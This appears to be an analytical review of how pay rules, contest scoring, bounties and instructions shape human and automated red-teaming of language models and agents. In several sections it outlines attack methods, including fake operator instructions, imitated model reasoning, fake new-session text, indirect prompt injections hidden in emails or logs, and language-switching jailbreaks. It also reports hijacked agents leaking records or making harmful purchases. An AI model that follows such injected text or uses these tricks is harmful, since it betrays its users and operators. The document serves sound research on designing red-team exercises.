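Rehse, Valet and Walter call this a backfiring effect and describe it as statistically significant on a two-sided test, but the p-values in their table are 0.050 and 0.074. The evidence for a fall in harassment is stronger (p = 0.005 and 0.016). Roughly pooling the two experiments, using standard errors implied by the p-values, gives a fall in novelty-weighted harassment of 0.019 (p of about 0.01). So the bonus probably did some damage, and it almost certainly did not bring the improvement the researchers had predicted.

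One of their robustness checks is less consistent. Novelty scores drop as the pool of earlier replies grows, so the researchers also compared only the last 15% of replies, when the pool was changing little. The gap was large in the first experiment (0.112 for control and 0.041 for the novelty group). In the second, it was smaller (0.106 and 0.084) and could easily be chance.

### Why the bonus might have failed

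Low effort is not a good explanation for the novelty group's lower harassment scores, because they were still lower in the second experiment, where the group earned slightly more than the control group and sent about as many messages. In the first experiment, the novelty group sent fewer messages per chat (8.5 compared with 9.3) and earned much less. The average scores imply that its members earned about 7% of B per chat, while control participants earned at least 22%.

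The researchers think that people struggled to pursue two goals at once. They note that people could see from the novelty score when their attempts weren't new, but not where to look for new ones. Among chats that used the same type of attack, they also found lower harassment scores in the novelty group than in the control group. In the first experiment, for example, chats that promoted violence averaged 0.35 in the control group and 0.23 in the novelty group.

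The two pay scales provide another test of this explanation, because they differed in how much novelty was worth relative to harassment, as well as in the level of pay. Under the first scale, raising novelty from 0.3 to 0.4 increased the bonus by a third. Under the second, assuming the researchers added one to the novelty score, the same improvement raised the score from 1.3 to 1.4 and the bonus by 8%. If people had been deliberately giving up harassment to gain novelty, they should have given up much less of it in the second experiment. Harassment was 28% lower than in the control group in the first experiment and 22% lower in the second, so a deliberate trade-off seems unlikely to be the main cause, and distraction fits the results better.

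The novelty group got a bonus, a second score on the screen and longer instructions explaining that score, and any of the three could have caused the distraction. Separating them would take at least two more groups, one that sees the novelty score without earning anything for it and one that earns the bonus without seeing live scores. The researchers also did not measure attention or mental effort directly.

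However, they also found that among replies with a harassment score of at least 0.10, average novelty was higher in the novelty group in both experiments (0.398 compared with 0.375 in the first, 0.391 compared with 0.376 in the second). They conclude that a novelty bonus can work if the project first sets a minimum level of harm.

This doesn't follow, because the filter undoes the randomisation. Suppose the bonus confused weaker participants so much that they stopped getting any harassing replies. The remaining replies would come mostly from stronger participants, who might have been more original anyway, so average novelty among successes could rise without anyone becoming more original. The filtered comparison also averages over replies instead of people, so a few prolific participants can shift it. A developer would want to know how many different harmful replies each group found in total,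 which these averages don't measure. Neither experiment tested a bonus that required a minimum level of harm.

### Popular attacks and productive people

The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 label the types of attack in each chat. The most common were hate speech, insults and the promotion of violence. Abusive language mostly didn't draw abuse in return, though people seem to have assumed it would. In the first experiment, chats with these attacks had average harassment scores between about 0.19 and 0.35. Less common approaches scored higher. Chats in which people asked the model to play a character averaged 0.52 in the control group, and those in which they asked for more or nastier versions averaged 0.55.

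Factors other than the methods themselves probably explain some of this difference. People ask for a nastier version when the model has already given them something nasty, so that label partly marks chats that were already going well. A chat could also have several labels, and its score counted towards each. Better red-teamers may also prefer role play. The results are a good reason to test whether teaching these methods helps, but they can't show how much a typical participant would gain.

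The novelty bonus did little to change the mix of attacks. Hate speech appeared in 37% of the novelty group's chats and 46% of the control group's in the first experiment, with a similar gap in the second, but the same few types of attack were the most common in every group. The average novelty score was similar for every type of attack, ranging from 0.33 to 0.43 in the first experiment. The score measured what a reply was about, so people had little reason to change how they attacked.

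A similar problem affects the finding about skill. Participants with above-median bonuses produced nearly all of the novelty-weighted harassment, and Rehse, Valet and Walter conclude that choosing skilled people matters more than designing incentives. But the bonus was a payment for harassment, so people with low bonuses had to have low scores. Luck alone would also produce some of this concentration. A fairer test of lasting skill would rank people by their first chat and then compare their scores in the other two.

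These results come from one weakly protected model and one kind of harm, harassing text. Beginners can easily recognise and ask for harassing text, which isn't true of, say, a flaw in how a model handles private data. Professionals might also cope better than beginners with two goals.

### Research on bonuses for creative work

Economists have asked more broadly whether money makes people more creative. According to Quartz's *Can you pay people to be more creative?*, some earlier research suggested that pay can reduce creativity by crowding out people's own interest in the task. *Creativity and Incentives* (Charness and Grieco, 2019) found in experiments with 328 participants that the effect depends on the task. Tournament pay, where people compete for money, raised creativity in "closed" tasks, which came with goals and constraints, but not in "open" tasks, which had no restrictions. Telling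 people how they ranked against their peers raised creativity in both.

Red teaming has features of both types. A request to extract a hidden credit card number has a clear goal but no set way to reach it. A request to find anything wrong with a model is close to fully open. If the result carries over to red teaming, money should motivate people more in exercises with specific targets, and a ranking might be a cheap way to motivate them in open-ended ones. A novelty bonus may make a task more open, because people have to be different to earn it but aren't told in what way. That would fit the disappointing results of the two experiments, though neither varied how open the task was.

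These results may not carry over to red-teaming, because the participants weren't attacking anything and they competed in a tournament rather than for a bonus that each person could earn independently. Charness and Grieco also estimated the effects of a piece rate and of a bonus for reaching a target, but they used a model fitted to the tournament data and didn't test people working under those rules.

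Pay may also affect which tasks people choose. Grieco and Llerena let some participants choose between an open and a closed task, for either flat or performance-based pay. The clearer people found the goal, the less likely they were to pick the open task, particularly when their pay depended on performance. If red-teamers can choose their challenges, a success bonus might therefore draw them towards the well-defined ones and leave vaguer harms with fewer attempts.

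Rehse, Valet and Walter cite a 2024 study by Speckbacher and Wiernsperger in which rewarding novelty and usefulness together risked crowding out one of the two. Rehse and colleagues had hoped to avoid this by multiplying the scores, so that neither was worth much without the other.

### A shared pot

OpenAI used a shared pot when it tested a training method for GPT-5-Mini, a small model from 2025. The method, described in *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), teaches a model which instructions take priority. Instructions from the model's provider come first, then those from an application's developer, then the user's, and finally any text returned by tools such as a search engine. In one type of task, a high-priority message tells the model to keep a PIN secret, and the red-teamer uses a lower-priority message to try to get the model to reveal it. A short program checks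 whether the model broke the rule, so there is little room for dispute about what counts as a success.

The 127 red-teamers were remote workers in the United States. Each took on ten combinations of a task type and a system. The system was the original model, the trained model, or the trained model with a monitor that checked its answers. Each combination had a bonus pot, to which OpenAI added $30 for every worker assigned to it. Most combinations had 17 workers, which made the pot $510. The workers who succeeded split the pot and also received their base pay.

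Guo and colleagues wanted people to try hard on hard tasks and not to share their methods, since sharing would make individuals look more capable than they were. Some simple mathematics shows how the rule does this. If m workers each succeed independently with probability r, a winner can expect to receive

30 × (1 − (1 − r)^m) / r dollars.

Multiplying by r gives the expected bonus for a worker who hasn't started yet. The last two columns below apply these formulas to the average success rates, assuming m = 17 and equally skilled workers.

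| System | Workers who succeeded | Attempts per task | Expected share for a winner | Expected bonus before starting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 36.2% | 33 | $83 | $30 |
| Trained model | 11.7% | 52 | $226 | $26 |
| Trained model with monitor | 7.1% | 43 | $302 | $21 |

A fixed bonus of $83 per success would also have an expected value of about $30 on the original model, but only about $10 on the trained model and $6 on the one with a monitor. The shared pot keeps hard tasks nearly as attractive as easy ones. It also discourages helping a colleague, because a sole winner who shares the method loses half the money.

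Attempts per task rose from 33 on the original model to 52 on the trained one. Guo and colleagues interpret this as greater effort, but if people stop once they succeed, a harder target takes more attempts even if nobody tries harder. The study had no group paid under a different rule, so it can't show how much the pot contributed.

A shared pot does not reward variety, because two people who find the same trick split the money just as they would if they had found different ones. It also discourages people from talking to each other, so nobody learns which approaches others have already covered. That suits a test of how well individuals can break a system, but it is a drawback when the aim is to find as many different failures as possible.

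### Attacker models trained by reward

Developers also train models to act as red-teamers. In reinforcement learning, a model writes attacks and receives a numerical reward for each. Training then makes highly rewarded attacks more likely. The reward formula resembles a payment rule, and researchers can record every attempt.

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for training an attacker and its target, separately or together. Chris Tava of Microsoft set out to reproduce a side effect of training them together, a loss of variety in the attacks. In the experiment that Tava (2026) reports in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each harmful request in a training set. An attack earned a reward of 1 if a judge model counted it as a success and 0 if not, which is a pure success bonus. Training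 then used each attack's advantage,

A = (r − average reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards.

If one attack in 16 works, its advantage is almost 4 and each failure's is about −0.26, so a single lucky success strongly influences what the model writes next. If all 16 work, every advantage is zero, so the rewards don't push the model to change, even if the 16 attacks are nearly the same.

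Tava measured variety as the average distance between the embeddings of attacks on the same request, relative to the untrained attacker. After 24 updates, the three runs had lost 37% to 39% of their original variety. The share of test requests on which the first attack worked rose from 4% or less to between 58% and 85%. Across the runs, attacks framed as fiction or hypotheticals grew from 14% of early successes to 63% of late ones.

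In two runs, variety rose at first, to 1.4 and 1.7 times its starting level, before falling. The loss also differed between runs. One ended with 79% of its successes in a single family of attacks, while another still had four families with at least 17% each. Attacks also became longer, and longer texts tend to have more similar embeddings. Comparing attacks of similar length gives a loss of 28% to 32%. All three runs used the same 26 test requests, and Tava decided when to stop after seeing interim results, so the exact figures are less certain than the overall decline in variety.

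A second paper, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), looks for the cause of the drop in variety. Variety fell even when the target never changed, so the drop did not require a target that learned to block some attacks and left fewer that worked. It also fell sooner against the fixed target. After 12 updates, the attacker facing a fixed target had kept 50% of its original variety, compared with 89% for the attacker whose target was also learning. By update 24 both were near 50%. This resembles the contrast between fixed and updated models in the human experiment by Wallace and colleagues. Tava had only one run of each type, so the difference in timing could be partly luck.

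The reward is the more likely cause. Successful attacks were less varied than the full set of attempts in all 72 updates of the three earlier runs, so a model that learns from its successes learns from a narrower sample at each update. New attacks that resembled a previous success also worked 13 to 14 percentage points more often than others during the first 12 updates. Late in training, at least 80% of the attacks in both the fixed-target and updated-target runs started with the same four words. Tava didn't test this explanation directly by trying a different reward.

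Training on success does not always reduce variety so much. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) raised an attacker's success rate from 34% to 85% on the kinds of goal it had trained on. Its successful attacks were only slightly less varied than those of the untrained model. Each prompt gave this attacker a specific example of the goal and suggested a way to disguise it, whereas Tava left the choice of strategy to the model. Some of the variety in the attacks may therefore have come from the varied instructions rather than the reward.

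Padmakumar and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, adding a reward for diversity, and got mixed results. Some runs produced attackers that were more varied and more successful on unfamiliar goals, while others became unstable and ended with very poor attackers. Adding a second goal was also risky in the human experiments, though a person might be distracted by it, which is different from a model's training breaking down.

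Even when training stays stable, the attacker can satisfy a diversity reward without finding anything new. *PIPETTE* (2026), a study of attacks that hide instructions in the material an AI agent reads, found that attackers could do this by rewording a few strategies. *CoFiBreak* (2026) notes that the distance between two attacks' embeddings depends heavily on the harm they ask for, so attacks that use the same trick to request different harms can be far apart. In the experiments by Rehse, Valet and Walter, participants could likewise raise their novelty score by changing the topic of the harassment and keeping the method.

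Both papers reward new strategies instead. *PIPETTE* records the strategies the attacker has used and gives a higher reward for ones the record doesn't cover. *CoFiBreak* rewards variety at two levels, the general strategy and the content of the attack apart from the harm it requests. Its attacker found 1.6 to 2.0 times as many working strategies as the best competing method. A project could likewise pay people a bonus for a new method instead of a new topic, but none of these studies tried that. The project would also need a way to recognise a method nobody has seen before. *CoFiBreak* uses a fixed list of strategies and cannot add to it during training.

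## Contests and bounties: prizes, scoring and the rules for accepted reports

People who enter contests and bounty programmes choose whether to take part, which targets to attack and when to give up, whereas crowdworkers mostly do the task a researcher gives them. Organisers can steer entrants mainly through the rules for what earns money or points, so those rules strongly affect what entrants try.

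Four kinds of programme are worth separating:

- A game offers points and status but little or no money. In Gray Swan's Proving Ground, people earn 10 points per successful attack and recognition for finishing first or coming back every week.
- A prize contest runs for a fixed time and divides a fixed sum among the best performers.
- A security bug bounty pays for flaws in software, such as a way to get into features a user has no permission to use.
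- A safety bounty pays for harmful behaviour by a model or AI agent, such as leaking a user's data because a web page contained instructions to do so.

Organisers use the terms "contest" and "bounty" loosely, but a contest costs the same however many weaknesses people find, while a bounty programme costs more with every report it accepts. The programme's owner therefore has a reason to define narrowly which reports qualify.

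### What contest scores reward

HackAPrompt was a 2023 contest to make language models ignore their instructions. According to *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023), competitors submitted a file with one prompt for each of ten challenges and chose which of three models each prompt would attack. Harder challenges were worth more points, a prompt that worked on ChatGPT scored double, and shorter prompts scored higher. Competitors could submit up to 500 times a day and follow their rank on a live leaderboard.

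These rules gave people a reason to try the hardest challenges and the hardest model. But a second solution to the same challenge added nothing unless it scored higher, and the easiest way to raise a working prompt's score was often to cut words from it. Real misusers have little reason to care about length, so their prompts would probably be longer than the ones collected.

Other contests have rewarded efficiency or speed. In the contest described in *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024), teams tried to extract secrets from 44 defended chatbots, and the best attack was the one that got the most secrets in the fewest attempts. This penalized speculative attempts. GSMA, the mobile industry's trade body, has a milder rule in its *Gen AI Red Team Challenge*, where ties go to whoever has the higher share of successful submissions. In the contest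 described in *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025), a level was worth less to teams that solved it late, and less again if many teams solved it. Like OpenAI's shared pots, this kept hard levels attractive, but it also rewarded speed.

Prizes for the first success make speed matter most. In *Surviving Power Outages, Beta Bugs, and Exploits*, Croft describes competing in Gray Swan's first big contest in September 2024, which had $40,000 in prizes and 25 unnamed models. Everyone rushed to break as many models as they could, on topics such as drugs and explosives that they might never have tried before. Croft was used to coaxing a model over a long conversation, but the rules allowed only a single message. Time pressure and the one-message rule shaped the mix of attacks much more than Croft's strengths did.

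Few of these rules penalise repetition. By contrast, the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for automated systems that find and repair software flaws, deducted points for submitting several repairs for one root cause, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025), a report on one of the entries. False submissions also lowered a team's score. Penalising repetition works there because a software flaw usually has a cause that judges can locate in the code. A language model's failure rarely has such a cause, so organisers tend to count something easier, such as how many models and tasks each person has beaten.

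### Gray Swan's 2025 agent contest

Gray Swan's contest of March and April 2025 targeted AI agents, which can use tools as well as talk. Nearly 2,000 people attacked 22 models whose names they couldn't see. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes 44 scenarios, each with a specific harmful behaviour to bring about. In one, participants had to get a medical clerk agent to reveal another patient's records. In another, they had to get a shopping agent to buy a gun for a user it knew to be 14. AI judges ruled on each submission immediately, and participants could appeal to human experts at the UK's AI Security Institute.

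Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* describes how the company split the $171,800 in prizes. A "break" is a successful attack. New behaviours were released in four weekly waves.

| Prize | Money | How to win it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaderboards | $86,000 | Break the most combinations of model and behaviour, with ties going to the fastest |
| Shared pools | $45,000 | Achieve any break, since all breaks in a period earn an equal share |
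| First-break bounties | $25,800 | Be the first to break every behaviour in a wave on one model ($300 each) |
| Over-refusals | $10,000 | Find the most cases of a model refusing a harmless request |
| Newcomers | $5,000 | Be one of the first 50 new users to succeed ($100 each) |

Participants could score only once for each combination of model and behaviour, so they had to move on after a success. If every success had earned a bonus, they would have stayed with the weakest model. The hard targets got more attention than the easy ones. Gray Swan recorded 118,905 chats with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which failed in 1.6% of them, and 57,382 with Llama 3.1 405B, which failed in 5.9%.

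The same rule gave people no reason to vary their methods. Someone with a trick that worked on one model could collect a new break by using it on the next. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports groups of nearly identical attacks that each worked on at least five behaviours and two models. One template, with only the harmful request changed, worked on 58% of behaviours on Gemini 1.5 Flash. In a contest with 44 behaviours, that would be about 25 breaks from one idea. Gray Swan required over-refusals to be "meaningfully distinct" from each other, whatever the model or behaviour, but had no such requirement for breaks.

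The most common methods were also general. Attackers inserted text that looked like new instructions from the agent's operator, text that imitated the model's reasoning and approved the request, or text suggesting that a new session had begun under different rules. Variants of the fake operator instructions worked on every model and for every behaviour.

The leaderboard could not show which of the top five contestants could find the most, because all five finished with exactly 924 breaks. That is 21 times 44, so they had probably elicited every behaviour from every model that counted, or come as close as the rules allowed. Only speed separated them, and their winnings ranged from $3,659 to $9,262.

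The contest included both direct attacks, in which the user types the harmful request, and indirect prompt injections, in which the attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email or a log file. Indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct ones in 5.7%. These figures are averages over user sessions, so they can be well above the contest's rate of one success per 29 attempts. If contestants had been free to choose any harm, they would have had good reason to concentrate on indirect attacks. The fixed list included both kinds, which kept people working on direct attacks even though they were harder.

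A model's ranking depended partly on when it entered the contest. Gray Swan added OpenAI's o3 late, and the paper warns that this may have inflated o3's failure rate. By then, contestants had spent weeks testing tricks they could use on it.

### Later contests and the 2026 relaunch

Gray Swan's next large contest, in late 2025, covered only indirect attacks and changed what counted as a success. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that in 32 of the 41 scenarios, the agent had to take the harmful action and also give the user a final answer with no sign of it. In those scenarios, an attack that took over the agent but left a trace in that answer earned nothing. The rule makes sense if the concern is attacks that users never notice, but it makes the contest undercount hijackings in general.

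The 464 participants competed for a $40,000 prize pool and made 271,588 attempts. They submitted 67,634 of these for judging, and the judges accepted 8,648 (13%). Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. To keep participants from all starting with the same model, Gray Swan gave each person a different set of false names for the models and listed the models alphabetically by those names. Most models had 130 to 160 attackers, so differences in their attack success rates are unlikely to come from large differences in the number of attackers.

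Successes on each model accumulated at a roughly constant rate throughout. This could mean that contestants never came close to exhausting the weaknesses, or that they kept applying a few good tricks to new scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact duplicates, so an attack with one changed word counted as new, and they found strategies that carried over to 21 of the 41 scenarios. The total of 8,648 is therefore a poor measure of how many different weaknesses people found.

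Gray Swan has since run the contest repeatedly, and on 20 October 2026 it relaunched its platform with a $300,000 edition. According to Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, the sponsors are Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, and new scenarios appear each week until 2 November. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the targets as production agent harnesses, the software that surrounds a model in a real product, and calls the event the largest and most realistic AI red-teaming challenge so far.

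More realistic challenges reduce the number of potential participants. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that setting up attacks on agents takes much more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did, and that fewer people are now able and willing to do it. About 15,000 people belong to the platform's online community, and he thinks the number would be falling if the company hadn't worked to keep them. Partly for this reason, the relaunch includes beginner challenges and training certificates.

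### DEF CON 2024: changing the rules after half a day

The bounty exercise at DEF CON in August 2024 is the best-documented case of organisers changing the rules and watching what happened. Over two days, 495 people produced 200 reports on OLMo, and the judges paid out $7,400 of a possible $10,000. A report earned money if it showed a need to change the model card, the developer's public description of what the model is for and how well it performs.

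The judges had told participants in advance what they wanted. AI Village's *Strategies for GRT2 Participants* lists six approaches from easy to hard. The easiest was to pick a use, such as medical advice or planning a scuba dive, and measure where the model was unsafe. Other approaches included recreating a known AI accident and checking groups of people whom the standard tests ignore. Getting past the safety filter was fifth, with a warning that a small collection of jailbreaks would not be enough.

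Most participants attacked the filter anyway. McGregor and colleagues attribute this to the audience, since people who attend a hacking convention like to defeat controls. The organisers may also have encouraged it by accident, because they had connected the filter to OLMo more permissively than intended, which made jailbreaks easier.

After half a day, the judges added a $50 tier for single prompts. According to AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes*, they also raised the main bounty tenfold, to $500, and went back through every report they had received. They paid more than 20 bounties, most of them for jailbreaks, so they then closed the $50 tier to jailbreaks.

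McGregor and colleagues blame the $50 tier for a flood of mass-produced jailbreaks. The tier probably did make the flood worse, but it reinforced a habit participants already had. People were sending in single jailbreaks when the rules paid nothing for them, and many of the reports that earned the first $50 payments must have been written before the tier existed.

The judges preferred general failures for a statistical reason. If a model behaves properly 99% of the time, a persistent tester will find a failure after about 100 attempts on average, and that failure adds little to what everyone already knew. The prizes had to reflect how much harder it is to demonstrate a pattern. With $500 for a full report and $50 for a single prompt, the report pays better only if it takes less than ten times as long as finding another prompt. For a practised jailbreaker it could easily take longer, which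 may be why the judges had to ban easy jailbreaks as well as raise the top prize.

McGregor and colleagues describe one participant, a security engineer, who the judges believe would have given up without the $50 payments. He began with single jailbreaks and was annoyed when the judges rejected them. The $50 tier kept him interested, and when it closed to jailbreaks, he responded by building stronger evidence. He went on to win two $500 bounties and a $1,000 prize for the best body of work. He earned $2,350 in total, so the other $350 would be seven $50 payments.

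The winner of the prize for the best single submission took a different approach, according to the winner's own account, published by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The winner also began with a jailbreak, getting past the filter by switching between languages and output formats, then added some statistics at the judges' suggestion and collected a bounty. On the second day, the organisers required all submissions to be in English because the judges had trouble grading text in languages such as Japanese and Korean.

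That rule excluded the kind of attack that had just worked. In the first section's formula, a(x) fell to zero for attacks in other languages because of which languages the judges could read, though OLMo remained as vulnerable to them as before. In Singapore's test, one plain question in Khmer did what took over an hour in English, which suggests how much a rule like this can leave unreported.

After talking to an organiser, the winner decided to attack the claims in the model card instead of the filter. The card didn't mention legal advice, so the winner asked OLMo to summarise laws that do not exist, and it made up their contents. The first version of the report had eight prompts. The judges replied that it was close to earning a top-tier bounty but needed 20 prompts, so the winner added 12 that asked about other invented documents. The extra prompts strengthened the evidence but added little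 breadth, since all 20 tested nearly the same thing.

The report identified a category of use for which OLMo was unsuitable, and it led the judges to add a warning to the model card. But McGregor and colleagues mention, apparently about the same report, that other OLMo documents already ruled out legal advice and that the organisers had not shown them to participants. The prize-winning flaw was therefore partly a gap in the documentation participants received, although OLMo did give false legal advice.

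These changes suggest that payment rules redirect people, but they don't show how much of the effect came from the money, because the prices, the eligible attacks, the language rule and the amount of personal coaching all changed within about a day, and there was no comparison group.

### What developers pay for

Permanent bounty programmes at first covered ordinary security flaws. When OpenAI opened its programme in 2023, with a top payment of $20,000, it asked people to report model safety problems through a separate form. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* quotes the company's explanation that such problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". OpenAI later raised the top security payment to $100,000, according to ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward*.

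Some harmful model behaviour is now in scope. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a separate Safety Bug Bounty. It covers:

- text from a third party that takes over a user's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak sensitive information
- other harmful actions by OpenAI's agents, if the harm is plausible and material
- leaks of the company's proprietary information, including about how its models reason
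- ways around its controls on accounts and automated use.

Jailbreaks are out of scope, as are other ways around the content rules with no demonstrated effect on safety. OpenAI runs private campaigns, which researchers must apply to join, for certain dangerous subjects such as biological risks in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. It may also pay for other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and have a specific fix. OpenAI therefore mostly answered its own 2023 objection by paying for harmful behaviour that does resemble a fixable bug.

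One condition is that an attack that takes over an agent must work at least 50% of the time. This makes reports easier to check, but an attacker doesn't need that much reliability. If a thousand agents read a web page with hidden instructions that work 10% of the time, about a hundred will follow them. A bounty hunter who found that attack would have to make it five times as reliable before it qualified. Gray Swan's contests required only one success.

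The pay also favours security. Quinn, writing for the news site DIGIT, reports that the safety programme pays up to $7,500, at a time when the top security payment was $100,000. In November 2026 OpenAI raised its security rewards again. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that for flaws rated medium, high or critical, the middle of the pay range rose on average to more than four times its earlier level. A critical flaw in a core product can now earn a base payment of up to $30,000, and an exceptional one can still earn $100,000, or $172,000 with all the bonuses.

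The bonuses are for well-documented reports, loyalty to the programme and testing newly launched features. The bonus for testing new features moves effort to products that few outsiders have examined. As Pogorelec describes it, the announcement does not raise the rewards for reporting harmful model behaviour. Someone who could do either kind of work would therefore have even more reason to look for software flaws, though many people who are good at manipulating models could not easily switch.

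Like OpenAI, Anthropic pays for reports of safety problems, and it announced an expansion of its model safety bounty in 2024. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* cites that announcement when discussing how little effort it takes to adapt existing attacks to new scenarios.

### Reports written by AI

Bounties rely on reports being costly to write. Suppose a programme pays $500 for an accepted report, and writing one takes $50 worth of someone's time. Submitting a report makes sense only if its chance of acceptance is above 10%. If an AI model can write a plausible report for $1, any chance above one in 500 is enough. The programme may then receive hundreds of worthless reports for each good one. Somebody still has to read them, and 500 reports at 15 minutes each would take 125 hours.

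In July 2026 the code-hosting site GitHub split its software security bounty programme into a public scheme and a private one because of a flood of AI-generated reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Safety bounties are at least as exposed to this problem, because their reports can take more work to check. Checking a claimed software flaw often means running some code, whereas McGregor and colleagues compare judging a report on a model's behaviour to a small peer review.

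Programmes can discourage bad reports by penalising them or by rewarding good ones. The AI Cyber Challenge lowered scores for false submissions. McGregor and colleagues recommend a reputation system that filters people by their past success, and say they would have blocked several participants whose data contradicted their claims. OpenAI encourages good reports with loyalty tiers and a bonus for good documentation. Gray Swan's 2025 rules banned automated tools.

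A private scheme that filters participants by reputation saves reading time mostly because fewer people can submit reports. The filter also keeps out newcomers, including those with unusual ideas.

### The case for contests, and the case against

Contests produce many attacks for little money. Gray Swan's spring 2025 contest paid less than ten cents in prizes per attempt and about $2.77 per success, not counting the cost of running the platform and judging the results. No developer could hire 2,000 testers for a month at that price. Contestants work for the chance of a prize, for rank and sometimes for a career. Only 161 of them won money in 2025, and Gray Swan later employed one of the five who tied for first place as a red-team engineer.

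The second advantage of contests is persistence. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, argues that fixed tests go out of date because real attackers keep adapting to each target, and that people in a contest adapt in the same way. In the first Gray Swan contest, three of the models were still unbroken after the planned 24 hours, so a one-day test would have recorded them as unbreakable. The company extended the event to a month to see whether anyone could break them.

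Open entry also brings in people recruiters would not have looked for. The best performer on Gray Swan's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. This advantage may be shrinking if Fredrikson is right that attacks on agents require more technical skill. However, he also thinks a student without a technical background could become fairly competent without years of experience.

However, a large collection of successful attacks can consist mostly of one trick. The best evidence on how much that matters comes from automated attackers. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment from the *PIPETTE* study in which two programs attacked the same small model. One produced 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers then trained a copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with unfamiliar attacks on 40 tasks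 known to be vulnerable. At worst, attackers hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 tasks and the other copy in 11.

A gap of eight tasks out of 40 could be chance, but the larger collection also produced the weaker defence in two of the three other set-ups. The researchers attribute this partly to the programs rewording a few techniques. Human contestants may well be more inventive than these programs, but a leaderboard that rewards the same trick again on a new target gives them a similar reason to repeat themselves. The developers who sponsor Gray Swan's contests receive the attacks partly to improve their models.

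Contests also favour harms that a judge can recognise quickly. In the late 2025 contest, software checked whether the agent had made a particular tool call, and a model scored the agent's final answer from 0 to 10. These checks work for an unauthorised payment, but it would be much harder to write a scoring rule for an agent that gives subtly bad advice over several weeks.

Organisers can ask people to judge originality directly. At a small DEF CON contest in 2025, Gray Swan offered four prizes of $250 for the attacks that a panel found most interesting, and told contestants that speed would not help. A panel can judge a few dozen entries this way, but not 62,000 successful attacks.

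## Task instructions: open requests, named harms, examples and definitions

Pay gives red-teamers a reason to attack, but the organisers' instructions tell them what to attack and how. When Meta asked crowdworkers to attack its chatbots in 2021, for example, its instructions had three separate parts:

- **What to look for.** Workers had to get the bot to use offensive language.
- **Help with the task.** Meta defined hate speech, personal attacks and profanity, but gave no examples of attacks.
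- **What not to do.** Workers had to avoid clearly offensive words in their own messages and could not write more than 30 words at a time.

Instructions can affect every term in the first section's formula: what people try, q(x); how often it works, p(x); and which reports reviewers accept, a(x). A prohibition pushes q(x) towards zero for whatever it covers. Under Meta's rules, its exercise could not have found an attack that needs one long message, but real misusers don't follow those rules.

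Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 with human attackers and 190 automated. They identified thirteen ways the instructions vary, such as how narrowly they name a harm, how long they are, and whether they include examples or definitions. The shortest were a single line for a model that developers had already trained to attack, and some ran to more than 500 words. Prohibitions mostly applied to people. For instance, one project told security professionals to document destructive actions without carrying them out. Developers of automated attackers, however, often told the model that no legal or ethical limits applied, because it might otherwise refuse the task.

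According to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the company often gives red-teamers open-ended instructions when it wants to discover new risks. For more structured tests, it may fix the subject, the threat model (who might attack, and how) and the format of the findings in advance.

### An open request: Anthropic's 2022 study

Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States and told them to make an AI assistant behave badly and say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". They suggested four topics:

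- its views on people from different cultures
- a general chat that drifts into inappropriate remarks
- help with a crime
- offensive content that the worker draws out indirectly, for instance by asking for the style of an extremist.

The instructions encouraged workers to make up their own topics, be creative and avoid obvious profanity. Each conversation was supposed to stick to one topic, and workers wrote a short plan before starting.

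The researchers deliberately left "harmful" undefined. At each turn, the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, so each message had two chances to succeed. At the end, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4.

Of the workers, 17 came from Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and earned $20 an hour. The other 307 came from Mechanical Turk and earned a piece rate of $7.50 to $9.50 for every five conversations. Some workers saved time with fill-in-the-blank attacks, asking for an insulting word for one group after another.

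The project collected 38,961 attacks on twelve models, all from 2022 or earlier. Reviewers gave 1,000 of the attacks up to two of 20 labels each. The five most common labels were discrimination and injustice, hate speech and offensive language, violence and incitement, non-violent unethical behaviour such as lying, and bullying and harassment. Self-harm, child abuse and terrorism were less common. "Other" was also common, so workers were attempting things that the researchers' list did not cover.

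This ranking fits the instructions, which asked for offensive remarks and suggested culture as the first topic. But every worker got the same instructions, so the study can't show how much the wording mattered. Ganguli and colleagues also encouraged workers to choose topics within their own tolerance for risk. This was a sensible protection, but it probably reduced the number of attacks involving the most upsetting harms.

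About 50 workers wrote roughly 80% of the attacks, so a small number of people also had a large influence on the results. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019), a study of ordinary language datasets, found that the text people write often reveals who wrote it. It warns that datasets are more prone to bias when a few people write most of the examples.

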